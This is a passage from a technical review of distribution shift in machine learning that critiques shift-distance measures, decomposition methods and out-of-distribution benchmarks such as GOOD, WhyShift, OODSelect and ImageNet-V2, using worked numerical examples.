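*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in practice while studying tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL. These models learn from millions of synthetic datasets, then take a new labelled training set as a prompt and predict labels for new inputs without further training. The paper introduces a monitor called CALD, which warns when such a model is likely to fail. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the test inputs while still fitting some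 labelled examples from the training domain. These goals conflict when the test inputs resemble the training data, which keeps the loss on the labelled examples high, but the model can meet both when the test inputs are unfamiliar. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the loss is unusually low.

Using CALD, Nguyen and colleagues detected a change in label frequencies that barely affected the models' accuracy, but not a relabelling that destroyed it. CALD could not detect the relabelling because it uses the test inputs and the model's predictions for them, and relabelling changes neither. It could detect the change in label frequencies because that also changes the inputs. Accuracy barely moved because overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by frequency. If a model is right on 90% of one class and 88% of the other, no change in their frequencies can move its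 accuracy by more than 2 points.

Ye and colleagues also computed MMD for their versions of Colored MNIST. In the training data, the strength of the link between colour and class was 0.1. As they raised it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the test data, their estimate of correlation shift rose to 0.67, while MMD stayed near 0.01.

This is a weaker objection to distances than the relabelling case, where the images are identical and no kernel could detect the swapped labels. If the digits keep their true labels, the images change, because shapes that were usually one colour are now usually the other. A domain classifier that compared each digit's colour with its shape could identify the right domain for 90% of images at the strongest setting. MMD probably stayed low because the overall proportions of colours and shapes stayed the same and only their combination changed. A better kernel or better features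 could have detected this shift.

### A larger distance doesn't mean a larger drop

Suppose a model takes two inputs, and the label is 1 when the first is between −2 and 2 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the second. In training, the first input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so almost every label is 1 and the model always predicts 1. If the first input shifts by 2 in the test data, the model's error rate rises to about 50%. If the second input shifts by 10 instead, the Wasserstein distance between the training and test inputs is five times as large, but the error rate stays near zero.

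Chen and Xia found something similar in a simulation with ten input variables. They used a logistic regression to generate the labels and trained another logistic regression on them, so the trained model learned the true relation well. Moving the test inputs further from the training inputs had only a minor effect on its error.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, provides an example using real business orders from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of the eight tasks is to predict one field of an order, such as its payment terms. Five tasks use the same six features of a whole sale, and three use the same seven features of a single item. Lee measured covariate shift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in two samples, and averaged it over the features. Changes in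 accuracy are in percentage points.

| Field to predict | Mean KS | Change in accuracy | Lee's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 0.50 | −0.2 | Mainly covariate |
| Sales group | 0.50 | +1.0 | Mainly covariate |
| Payment terms | 0.50 | +4.0 | Mainly covariate |
| Delivery terms (sale) | 0.50 | +7.6 | Covariate and concept |
| Shipping condition | 0.50 | +11.9 | Covariate and concept |
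| Plant | 0.86 | −8.7 | Mainly covariate |
| Shipping point | 0.86 | +13.1 | Covariate and concept |
| Delivery terms (item) | 0.86 | +63.4 | Covariate and concept |

Two of the three item tasks have accuracy changes that differ by 72 points, although both have a mean KS of 0.86. The three tasks have the same inputs and differ only in the label, so any distance between input distributions must be the same for all three.

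Oddly, every feature has a KS value of exactly 0 or 1, so 0.86 means that six of the seven features have a value of 1. A value of 1 means that the feature's values in the two periods do not overlap. Yet Lee also reports that 61% of the distinct codes for the sales organisation, a feature with a KS of 1, occur in both periods. These figures can hardly both be right, and the error may come from how the software converted codes to numbers. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between tasks with the same inputs.

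Lee's classification is harder to defend. The four tasks labelled as having concept (conditional) shift are exactly those whose accuracy rose by more than 7 points. Lee doesn't state a rule for this, and a change in accuracy is not evidence of a change in P(Y|X). In the covariate-shift column of the first table, for example, the error rate more than doubles while P(Y|X) stays fixed. Lee also notes that accuracy can rise because the test data contain more of the common classes, even if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. By the same rule, the plant task's 8.7-point fall counts as mainly covariate shift, but new labels could just as easily cause a fall.

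The comparison has two further weaknesses. First, the KS statistic compares the training period with the test period, but the change in accuracy is measured from a validation period in early 2020 to the test period. A large rise may therefore mean only that the model did badly in early 2020. Second, a domain classifier could tell the domains apart with more than 99.9% accuracy. With equal sample sizes, this leaves at most 1% of examples with a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9, so even a better method could hardly detect from these data whether P(Y|X) had changed.

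### Harm depends on the model

Lee mainly studied conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. On data like its calibration data, the set should contain the true label at least 90% of the time. After the shift, this coverage fell by 77.1 percentage points for payment terms and by 0.1 points for the sales office, though both tasks have a mean KS of 0.50. Coverage fell by an average of 46 points for the five tasks with the smaller distance and 13 points for the three with the larger one.

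MMD, a domain classifier and the population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit scores, all detected a shift in every task. None had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the loss of coverage. But the eight tasks draw on only two sets of inputs, so this is mainly evidence that distances fail to separate tasks with the same inputs. It is weaker evidence about how well they would rank tasks with different inputs.

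The loss of coverage also depends on the model. For the shipping condition, LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, lost 71.6 points of coverage on average over 50 runs. A single run of CatBoost, a similar method, lost 1.1 points on the same data. For the shipping point, LightGBM lost 18.5 points and CatBoost lost 61.8. No measure that uses only the data could have predicted all four figures, because it would give both models the same value.

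Lee therefore proposes measuring the model itself, by the share of its total feature importance that belongs to its most important feature. A model that relies on one feature fails badly when that feature changes. Across 16 tasks, the rank correlation between this share and LightGBM's loss of coverage was 0.85. Among the eight order tasks, it was 0.83 for LightGBM but only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for a small neural network. Lee chose the 40% warning threshold using those eight order tasks. On eight other datasets, that threshold flagged one of the two serious failures. The measure is promising for one family of models, but a low value does not rule out a serious failure.

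Nguyen and colleagues make the same argument against using distances for monitoring. Tests that compare only inputs also raise alarms for harmless shifts, and people who get many false alarms start to ignore them. On 14 datasets, the detector CALD matched or beat 15 others on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on harmless ones. Its signal tracked the harm a shift caused more closely than it tracked the shift's size.

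Two facts weaken this result. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for their main comparison using known out-of-distribution data, which a real user would not have, and their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover that choice. Their theorem that the loss is lower under shift also requires a condition that none of the ten benchmarks they checked met. When they measured the mechanism behind the theorem directly, they found it on nine of the ten.

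### The answer depends on the features

Two networks can give different distances for the same pair of domains, even when their predictions are identical. For example, doubling every feature and halving the weights of the final layer leaves all predictions unchanged but doubles the Wasserstein distance. Chen and Xia's error bound accounts for this because it multiplies the distance by the Lipschitz constant of the final layer, which halves. A distance reported without that constant is not corrected for the scale of the features.

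Some training methods are designed to make the distance small. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) uses labelled training images and unlabelled test images to learn features that predict the label in the training domain but don't show which domain an image came from. Cai and colleagues used their decomposition, DISDE, to find out why this often fails to improve accuracy. The task was to recognise land use in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The test images also come from a different mix of world regions. Cai and colleagues replaced X with the features from each network's second-to-last layer. The table gives the terms in percentage points of accuracy lost.

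| Training method | Familiar-input term | Conditional term | New-input term | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

DANN cut the sum of the two input terms from 7.44 points to 1.74, as intended. But the conditional term rose by 5.33 points, so the total barely changed. DANN was no more accurate on the test images than plain training. The standard errors are at most 0.40 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the pattern.

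Aligning features can turn a covariate shift into a conditional shift. In the toxin example, a pure covariate shift, a network could remove the distance between the domains by ignoring exposure and giving everyone the same feature value. The probability of illness given that value would then be the overall illness rate, which rises from 0.10 in one domain to 0.225 in the other. This is a conditional shift, even though the people and their illnesses are unchanged. Whenever the features have the same distribution in both domains but the label frequencies differ, the probability of a label must differ for some feature values, because the label's overall frequency is the average of those probabilities.

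Part of DANN's conditional term may be an artefact of the domain classifier. Cai and colleagues used logistic regression, and DANN trains its features to make domains hard to classify. If the domains' features still differed in ways that logistic regression could not detect, DISDE would have included the effect of those differences in the conditional term, as it does whenever the domain classifier is too weak. A more flexible classifier would have helped to settle this. The finding that DANN did not reduce the total drop doesn't depend on the classifier.

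Other benchmarks also suggest that aligned features don't guarantee accuracy. On the four datasets that Ye and colleagues classed as mainly diversity shift, plain training averaged 70.5% accuracy. DANN, MMD and CORAL, which align features across the training domains, averaged 69.6%, 69.7% and 69.5%. Nearly all of the difference came from Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife camera images, where the three methods were 3 to 4 points worse. On the other three datasets, they were within about half a point of plain training. Alignment did lower the error in Chen and Xia's experiment on ColoredMNIST, so its effect varies with the data.

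### Sampling error looks like distance in high dimensions

The Wasserstein distance between two samples is above zero even if their domains are identical, because the samples themselves differ. With many features, it can be very large. In 70 dimensions, two random points from the same standard normal distribution are typically about 12 units apart. Pairing the points of two samples optimally reduces this distance somewhat, but the paired points are still far apart.

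Chen and Xia demonstrated this with pairs of samples from one normal distribution, so the true distance was zero. The usual estimate rose steadily with the number of dimensions, and much larger samples reduced it only a little. In theory, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. Halving it takes about 1,000 times as many examples in 10 dimensions, and more than 10²¹ times as many in 70. Chen and Xia's network for PACS has 2,048 features, and PACS has fewer than 10,000 images.

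Their correction splits each sample into two halves, P₁ and P₂ for the training domain and Q₁ and Q₂ for the test domain, and computes

W² = | ½W(P₁,Q₁)² + ½W(P₂,Q₂)² − ½W(P₁,P₂)² − ½W(Q₁,Q₂)² |

The measured distance between halves of different domains includes both the true distance and sampling error. Two halves of the same domain differ only by sampling error, so subtracting the square of their distance corrects the estimate. Suppose two halves of one domain are 10 units apart and the true distance between the domains is 3. In high dimensions, the shift and the sampling error are nearly perpendicular, so their squares add, and halves of different domains are about √(100 + 9) = 10.4 units apart. The usual, uncorrected estimate would be 10.4 for these domains and 10 for identical ones. The corrected estimate is √(109 − 100) = 3 for these domains.

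Chen and Xia moved one normal distribution away from another in a 70-dimensional simulation, and the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance. The test favours the estimate because the squares add almost exactly when a distribution moves without changing shape. They also prove that the estimate converges, but only for samples above an unstated size. One lemma they use requires the sample size to grow at least as fast as ε^−(d+2) for an error of ε in d dimensions. For 70 dimensions and an error of 0.5, this is more than 10²¹, so the simulation is better evidence than the theorem for samples of ordinary size.

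Chance can also make the subtraction negative. The formula takes the absolute value, so results of 4 and −4 both become a distance of 2. To check whether a small distance reflects more than chance, an analyst can shuffle the domain labels among the examples many times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the original.

The correction applies only to the covariate term of DataShifts. For the conditional term, Chen and Xia use the uncorrected pairing, and argue that high dimension inflates the distances between inputs but mostly does not change which inputs are paired. Their result gives limited support for this, because it bounds the error in the pairing by the distance between each sample and the distribution it came from, which shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

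The Fréchet distance tends to be too large when estimated from finite samples. With 2,048 independent features of variance 1 and 1,000 examples per domain, the squared distance between the two sample means averages 4.1 even when the true means are equal, and the Fréchet distance includes all of it. A domain classifier usually underestimates the difference between domains, because any differences it has not learned make the domains look more alike on held-out examples than they are. Estimates from different methods or sample sizes are therefore hard to compare.

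### Where distances are useful

Distances are still well suited to detecting that inputs have changed, which doesn't require labels or deciding which type of shift occurred. A designer who claims that a test set contains new kinds of inputs should be able to show that its distance from the training data is well above the distance between two random halves of the training data.

They also appear in valid bounds on test error, as long as the bound includes another term. Chen and Xia list nine earlier bounds, based on MMD, optimal transport and other distances. Seven of them contain a joint error, λ, and have roughly the form

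test error ≤ training error + distance + λ

where λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single model in the chosen class can achieve. The other two replace λ with an explicit term for conditional shift. If the test domain swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" on the same photographs, the distance is zero, but every model that is right in one domain is wrong in the other, so λ is 1. The bound is still true, and all the information is in the term that requires test labels. Papers that minimise the distance and assume that λ is small have assumed away this case.

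Distances can also rank test sets by error rate when the test sets differ from the training data in the same way. In the example with two inputs, moving the first input by 1, 1.5 and 2 units gives error rates of 2%, 16% and 50%. A designer could use a distance to grade test sets by the severity of one kind of blur, or by the years since the training data was collected, after checking on a few labelled test sets that error rises with distance. The ranking fails when some of the test sets differ in the second input instead.

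### When a shift in inputs predicts a shift in labels

Distances may also contain some information about conditional shift. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler found that the measured size of a covariate shift can help predict the size of the conditional shift. This is surprising because the definitions don't link the two. One explanation is that many small, unrelated causes disturb inputs and labels together. For example, two hospitals may differ in referral patterns, local habits and recruitment, with no overall direction to the differences.

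Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, turn this idea into a model. They divide the space of all combinations of inputs and labels into many small cells, then make each cell slightly more or less common at random. Because each cell fixes both inputs and labels, this changes P(X) and P(Y|X) at once. For any fixed function f of the inputs and labels, the difference between its averages in the two samples then has a variance of about

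(1/n_P + 1/n_Q + δ²) Var(f)

The first two terms are ordinary sampling error for samples of size n_P and n_Q, and δ² is the strength of the random shift. The same δ² applies to every function, so an analyst can estimate it from the inputs and use it for the labels.

Suppose each domain has 1,000 examples, and the squared difference between the domains' means, measured in standard deviations, averages 0.012 across the inputs. Sampling error accounts for 0.002 of this, which leaves δ² = 0.010. The model then predicts that the mean of any other quantity typically differs between the domains by about 0.1 standard deviations. A classifier's 0-1 loss is one such quantity. At an error rate of 10%, its standard deviation is 0.3, so the error rate should typically change by about 3 percentage points. Under the model, a rise and a fall are equally likely.

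Jin and Rothenhäusler also allow a systematic shift in some inputs, which they correct by reweighting, and they treat the remaining shift as random. They tested their estimators on three real datasets with many sites by estimating an average outcome at a new site. The estimators consistently had smaller errors than methods that only reweight for covariate shift. When those methods' intervals missed the true value too often, the new estimators' intervals contained it more often.

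This supports the model for sites that differ in many minor ways, such as hospitals or survey panels, but gives little reason to apply it to most out-of-distribution benchmarks, whose designers usually choose one large, systematic difference. The model assumes that every cell keeps some of its probability, so the test domain can't contain a style of image that the training domain lacks. A new diagnostic rule also violates the model, because it changes many labels in the same direction without changing the inputs. An analyst would estimate a δ² of about zero from those inputs and predict almost no change in the labels. Jin and Rothenhäusler provide checks of the model that use only covariates, but these wouldn't detect such a change, so a designer who relies on δ² still needs some labelled test data.

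## Building test sets with a chosen kind of shift

A designer who decides which examples go into training and which into testing can build in a particular kind of shift instead of inferring it afterwards. Kinds of shift are easiest to compare within one dataset, because two datasets usually differ in many other ways. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore split each of the 11 datasets in the *GOOD* benchmark several times. The datasets contain graphs (nodes joined by links), such as molecules or networks of papers that cite each other. For each dataset, they chose one or two features that should not affect the label. For each feature, they made one split with a covariate shift, one with a concept shift (their name for conditional shift) and one at random, for 51 splits in all.

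### Two splits of the same coloured digits

One of the datasets contains handwritten digits, which Gui and colleagues converted to graphs and coloured. Colour is the feature that shouldn't matter, because it doesn't change which digit is shown.

The covariate split uses seven colours, which are unrelated to the digits. Images in the first five colours form the training set, those in the sixth form the validation set and those in the seventh form the test set. The concept split uses ten colours. In the training set, each colour goes mostly with one digit. For example, most red digits might be 7s. This link is weak in the validation set and absent from the test set.

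The table gives the accuracy of plain training, in percent.

| Split | Training domain | Test domain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3 | – | – |
| Covariate | 78.0 | 28.6 | 49.4 |
| Concept | 90.0 | 42.9 | 47.1 |

The two drops are almost the same size but have different causes. In the covariate split, the model did about as well on the training colours as in the random split, but failed on a colour absent from the training data. In the concept split, colour raised accuracy in the training domain by 12.7 points over the random split, and the model lost this advantage on the test set. Compared with the random split, test accuracy was 49 points lower in the covariate split but only 34 points lower in the concept split.

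Neither covariate shift nor concept shift is harder in general. When Gui and colleagues split sentences by length for a sentiment task, accuracy fell by 8.5 points in the covariate split and 22.0 in the concept split. On synthetic graphs, it fell by 23.9 points in the covariate split and 10.6 in the concept split.

### Whether each split isolates its shift

In the covariate split of the digits, shapes and label frequencies are the same in every colour, and only P(X) changes. Nobody could confirm this from the coloured images alone, because the training and test sets share no colours and so have no common support. A designer could confirm it by converting the images to greyscale, which makes the inputs overlap completely, and then comparing the labels of similar shapes.

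The concept split is not a pure concept shift if X is the whole image. Gui and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed, but they concede that P(X) changes too, because linking colours to digits makes some combinations of colour and shape more common. For example, if all ten colours are equally common and 90% of red digits are 7s in training but 10% in testing, red 7s fall from 9% of all images to 1%.

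P(Y|X) doesn't change either. Gui and colleagues assume the shape fully determines the digit, so a red 7 has the label 7 in both domains. When X is the whole image, this is a covariate shift with a spurious correlation, like the animals on snow in the dataset Ye and colleagues built from NICO. It would be a pure conditional shift if X were the colour alone.

Designers have less control over real data, because they can't freely change a feature of a molecule, for example. For covariate splits of real data, Gui and colleagues sort the examples by the chosen feature and cut the list into domains. This is safe only if the feature is unrelated to the label. In one of their tasks, the label is the subject of a computer science paper and the feature is its year of publication. Subjects gain and lose popularity, so the label frequencies will probably differ between domains as well.

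One way to make a concept split of real data is to keep or discard each example with a probability that depends on both its feature and its label. This creates a conditional shift if the inputs don't fully determine the label. For example, suppose half of the molecules with a certain description are active. Keeping 90% of the active ones and 10% of the inactive ones raises the active share from 50% to 90%. The kind of shift this procedure produces therefore depends on how noisy the labels are.

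Gui and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant features may be hard to separate from relevant ones, but expect this not to affect the benchmark because the shifts are so large. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison between training methods, but it doesn't justify the names of the splits.

Comparing covariate and concept splits of the same dataset is useful because it holds the dataset fixed. On an HIV drug dataset split by molecule size, DIR, a method that looks for the part of a graph that determines the label, scored 72.6 on the concept split, against 63.3 for plain training. On the covariate split, it scored 57.1 against 59.9. But on the concept split of the digits dataset, DIR scored only 22.7% against 42.9% for plain training, so the type of shift alone doesn't determine which method works.

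### The dispute over stable labelling

Gui and colleagues wanted shifts that a model could in principle learn to handle from the training data. Zhang and colleagues designed NICO++ with the same aim, so they wanted a small concept shift.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, object that benchmarks with stable labelling leave out the shifts that matter most in tables of data. They measured how well a model trained on one demographic group serves another, using a quantity called relative regret:

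relative regret = (test error of the model trained on P) / (test error of the best model for Q) − 1

If the transferred model is wrong for 22% of people and the best model is wrong for 20%, the relative regret is 0.10. Relative regret was small in five popular comparisons, such as white men against non-white women in a census dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude that P(Y|X) is largely the same across those groups. Small regret does not establish this, because the probability of a label can rise from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the best prediction.

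Liu and colleagues then built WhyShift, a benchmark with larger conditional shifts. It uses five datasets, three from the US census and two about traffic. The main study covers seven settings, most of which have training and test data from different places, with 169 pairs of training and test domains. They ran 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations and used DISDE to split each drop in accuracy between covariate and conditional shift. The table shows one pair from each setting. R² measures how well a straight line through all the configurations predicts test accuracy from training-domain accuracy.

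| Task and domains | Drop (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
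| Income, younger → older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

For the last row, Liu and colleagues created the covariate shift themselves. They drew 80% of the training data from people aged 25 or younger and reversed the proportions in the test data.

Liu and colleagues report that conditional shift was the main cause of the drop in 80% of the 169 pairs, but later in the same paper they say it caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% of them. They also describe the 169 pairs inconsistently, once as all the possible pairs and once as those with a drop of more than 8 points. If the second description is right, the finding is about the causes of large drops, and conditional shift may be less common among pairs of domains in general. These figures are from the 2023 version of the paper, which they have revised several times, most recently in August 2025.

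A weak domain classifier would make DISDE overstate the share due to conditional shift, but the errors would have to be very large to overturn a finding of 80% or more.

In WhyShift, the ranking of algorithms changed from one setting to another, and a model's accuracy in the training domain predicted its test accuracy much less well in five of the settings than in the two dominated by covariate shift. Gardner and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from TableShift, that better accuracy in the training domain is likely to bring better accuracy elsewhere. Following that advice in WhyShift would work well for the last two rows of the table but poorly for the accident data. However, only two rows represent covariate shift, and one of them is artificial. Among the other five, R² doesn't fall as the conditional share rises, and it is highest for the taxi data, where the share is 100%.

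The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues accept that strong conditional shifts are unlikely in images and text, where the input usually contains what an annotator needs to choose the label, and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark consists of photographs. For tabular data, requiring labelling to stay stable would exclude many of the failures that users meet.

A benchmark with conditional shift can also remain solvable if it provides a few labels from the test domain. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested this on 7,650 pairs of US states. They wrote each table row as text, turned it into a vector with a large language model, and trained a small network on the vectors. Fine-tuning that network on 32 labelled examples from the test state improved performance on the public insurance task by 1.2 points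 on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500 worst pairs. They used another 32 labelled examples to choose the model's settings, so such a benchmark needs to state how many test labels each method may use and for what.

### Finding where the labelling differs

A designer who finds a conditional shift will want to know which inputs it affects. Liu and colleagues propose a method that compares labels only where both domains have data:

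1. Train a domain classifier and use it to weight both samples towards the shared distribution pq/(p+q), as in DISDE.
2. Fit one model, f_P, to the weighted training examples and another, f_Q, to the weighted test examples.
3. Compute |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| for the pooled examples.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree to this gap, again with the weights, and report the branches where it exceeds a chosen threshold.

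A shallow tree describes each region with a few readable conditions. For income in California and Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college-educated people in business and educational jobs. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting new labels in such a region instead of across the whole test domain. They report that this can be useful, but call their case study a heuristic illustration.

The gap is never negative, so errors in the two models raise its average instead of cancelling out. If both models estimate the same probability with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average gap will be 0.056 even without a shift. The method also fits the models and the tree to the same examples, so it can report a region where the difference is due to chance. A designer can check for both problems by running the method on two random halves of one domain, and by testing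 any region it finds on new data, as SHIFT does for subgroups.

### How missing variables produce conditional shifts

Liu and colleagues conjecture that conditional shifts are common in tabular data because important variables are missing. In the West Virginia experiment with DISDE, for example, leaving out the education column turned a covariate shift into a conditional one. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains why a missing variable often changes several distributions at once.

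Let U be the missing variable, and suppose its distribution differs between domains. If U affects only the inputs, and the inputs cause the label, the result is covariate shift. If U affects only the label, and the label causes the inputs, the result is label shift. If U affects both directly, it is a hidden confounder, and P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can all change together.

For example, let X be whether a person exercises, Y whether they are ill, and U, which nobody recorded, whether they are old. The two domains differ only in their share of old people. In both, 20% of old people and 60% of young people exercise. Among old people, 40% of those who exercise and 50% of those who don't are ill. Among young people, the figures are 10% and 20%.

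| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of old people | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| P(exercise) | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| P(ill) | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| P(ill\|exercise) | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| P(ill\|no exercise) | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| P(exercise\|ill) | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Every row of the table changes between domains, although people of the same age and habits have the same risk in both. If the designer adds age to X, the table shows a pure covariate shift.

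A hidden confounder can reverse the relation between X and Y. Reddy and colleagues simulated domains in which Y rises with X within each domain but falls with X in the pooled data, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. A linear regression on the pooled data learned the wrong direction, and three methods that look for relations common to all domains behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each domain's inputs, such as their mean and quantiles, recovered the right direction. Adding a variable that carried information about the confounder worked even better.

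The relation between inputs and labels may be stable given all the relevant variables but unstable given only the recorded ones, so whether a benchmark is solvable depends on which columns it includes. A designer who can't record the confounder can still include substitutes for it, such as postcode in place of income.

### When training and test accuracy rise together

Across many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training domain also have higher accuracy in the test domain, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern reveals a fault in the benchmarks, rather than showing that improving ordinary accuracy is enough. Some models that rely on spurious correlations should be more accurate in the training domain but less accurate in the test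 domain. If this never happens, the test set probably doesn't contain the shift that would expose their reliance on those correlations.

Suppose a model can recognise an animal by its shape or by its background. Shape gives the right answer for 80% of images in every domain, and background gives the right answer for 95% of training images. If a model uses the background on a randomly chosen fraction w of images and shape on the rest, its training-domain accuracy in percent is 80 + 15w. If the background is right for 85% of test images, test accuracy is 80 + 5w, so models that rely more on the background are more accurate in both domains. If the background is right for only 10% of test images, test accuracy is 80 − 70w, so models that rely more on the background are less accurate on the test set.

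In this example, relying on the background begins to hurt once the background is right for fewer than 80% of test images, because it is then less reliable than the shape. The spurious correlation doesn't have to reverse, but changing its strength isn't enough unless the background's reliability falls below 80%.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Relying on the tubes would raise the model's score on a test set where most patients with the condition already have one, but it would be dangerous for new patients, who don't have one yet. Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the well-known datasets they audited. They recommend prioritising benchmarks without it, and suggest looking for natural interventions,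 such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

*Spawrious* (2023) had made a related criticism of individual datasets, such as the satellite benchmark WILDS-FMoW, whose test images are several years newer than its training images but don't reverse the spurious correlations in the training data. Colored MNIST does reverse them, but how well methods perform on it depends heavily on the training domains. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), standard methods did badly on a domain with a reversed link between colour and label (−90%) when the training domains had links of +90%, +80% and +70%. Replacing the +70% domain with one at −80% brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. A designer can therefore make the same test domain nearly unsolvable or quite manageable by changing the training domains.

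One reply to the critique is that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps across a whole natural test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, attribute this view to a 2022 paper by Wenzel and colleagues. They answer that such a correlation may still harm particular groups, and they developed OODSelect to find the examples where this happens.

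OODSelect trains hundreds or thousands of models on the same training domains and records which test examples each model gets right. It then searches for a subset of a given size on which models with higher training-domain accuracy do worse. To avoid results that hold only for the models used in the search, Salaudeen and colleagues measure the final correlation between training-domain accuracy and subset accuracy on a separate set of models. The table shows the size of the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

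| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the subset. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Choosing the images farthest from the training data in CLIP's feature space also failed to find the weak and negative correlations, which fits the earlier evidence that distances do not detect changes involving labels.

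These results weaken the first paper's diagnosis but support its concern. A benchmark with accuracy on the line may still contain the harmful shift, because other examples can outweigh it in the average. The small subset for PACS suggests that such shifts are rare in that benchmark.

It is less clear that the subsets reveal spurious correlations. In a task with two classes, a better model is more often "wrong" on mislabelled examples, so label errors alone would produce a negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that general difficulty and label noise don't explain the result, because the correlation is near zero on the examples that models misclassify most. But nearly all models fail on those examples, so there is little variation to correlate. It is unlikely that three quarters of the X-rays are mislabelled, but hospitals may differ in what they record as a finding, which would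 be a conditional shift. OODSelect can't distinguish these causes, so someone has to inspect the labels of the subset it finds.

The lack of a linear relationship between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is equally ambiguous. This relationship disappeared for several source-target pairs in WhyShift, where missing variables are a plausible cause, so a benchmark without it does not necessarily test spurious correlations.

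Separate scores for each test condition are easier to interpret than one combined score. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested text classifiers trained on data in which a cue about an actor predicted the label. It compared plain training with IRM, a method that penalises features whose best classifier differs between training domains.

| Test condition | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
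| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Simple average | 73.4% | 70.4% |

Plain training has higher average accuracy than IRM, but its accuracy varies by 30 points between conditions, while IRM's varies by less than 6. Which model is better depends on how often the cue will be misleading in use, so average accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them.

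Another remedy is to remove the effect of general skill. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) predicts each model's score on a test set from its training-domain score, then correlates the prediction errors between test sets. A positive correlation means that models that do better than predicted on one test set also tend to do so on the other. This lets researchers compare test sets even when the raw scores mostly follow training-domain accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

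### ImageNet-V2 and an unintended shift

A test set can also contain a shift that its designers tried to avoid. In 2019, researchers built ImageNet-V2 as a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Models were still about 12 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set.

One possible explanation was that the new images were harder to recognise. The designers had tried to prevent this by measuring each image's selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that it shows a given class. They asked about ten annotators per image, then chose new images whose frequencies matched those of the originals.

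*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) showed that this matching introduced a bias. With ten annotators, the observed frequency is a noisy estimate of the share that a very large group would give. Suppose clear images have a true frequency of 0.9 and unclear ones 0.5, and that 80% of the original images but only 20% of the new candidates are clear. Among images that exactly eight of ten annotators selected, the average true frequency is then 0.88 for the original images and 0.71 for the new ones. Both groups have the same observed frequency, but the new one contains a much larger share of unclear images whose observed frequency was above their true frequency by chance.

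Engstrom and colleagues tested the explanation by collecting new selection frequencies for all of ImageNet-V2 and part of ImageNet, from annotators who could not tell which dataset an image came from. The new measurements showed the gap that the bias would produce. When they repeated the matching with fewer annotators, which added noise, accuracy on the resulting dataset fell. They estimate that correcting for the bias leaves only about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

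Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a covariate shift towards unclear images. Ye and colleagues' high estimate of correlation shift in ImageNet-V2 is too uncertain to contradict this. Designers can learn from this case to select images with one set of annotations and check them with a separate set, because selection turns chance errors in the first set into a systematic difference.

### A procedure for designers

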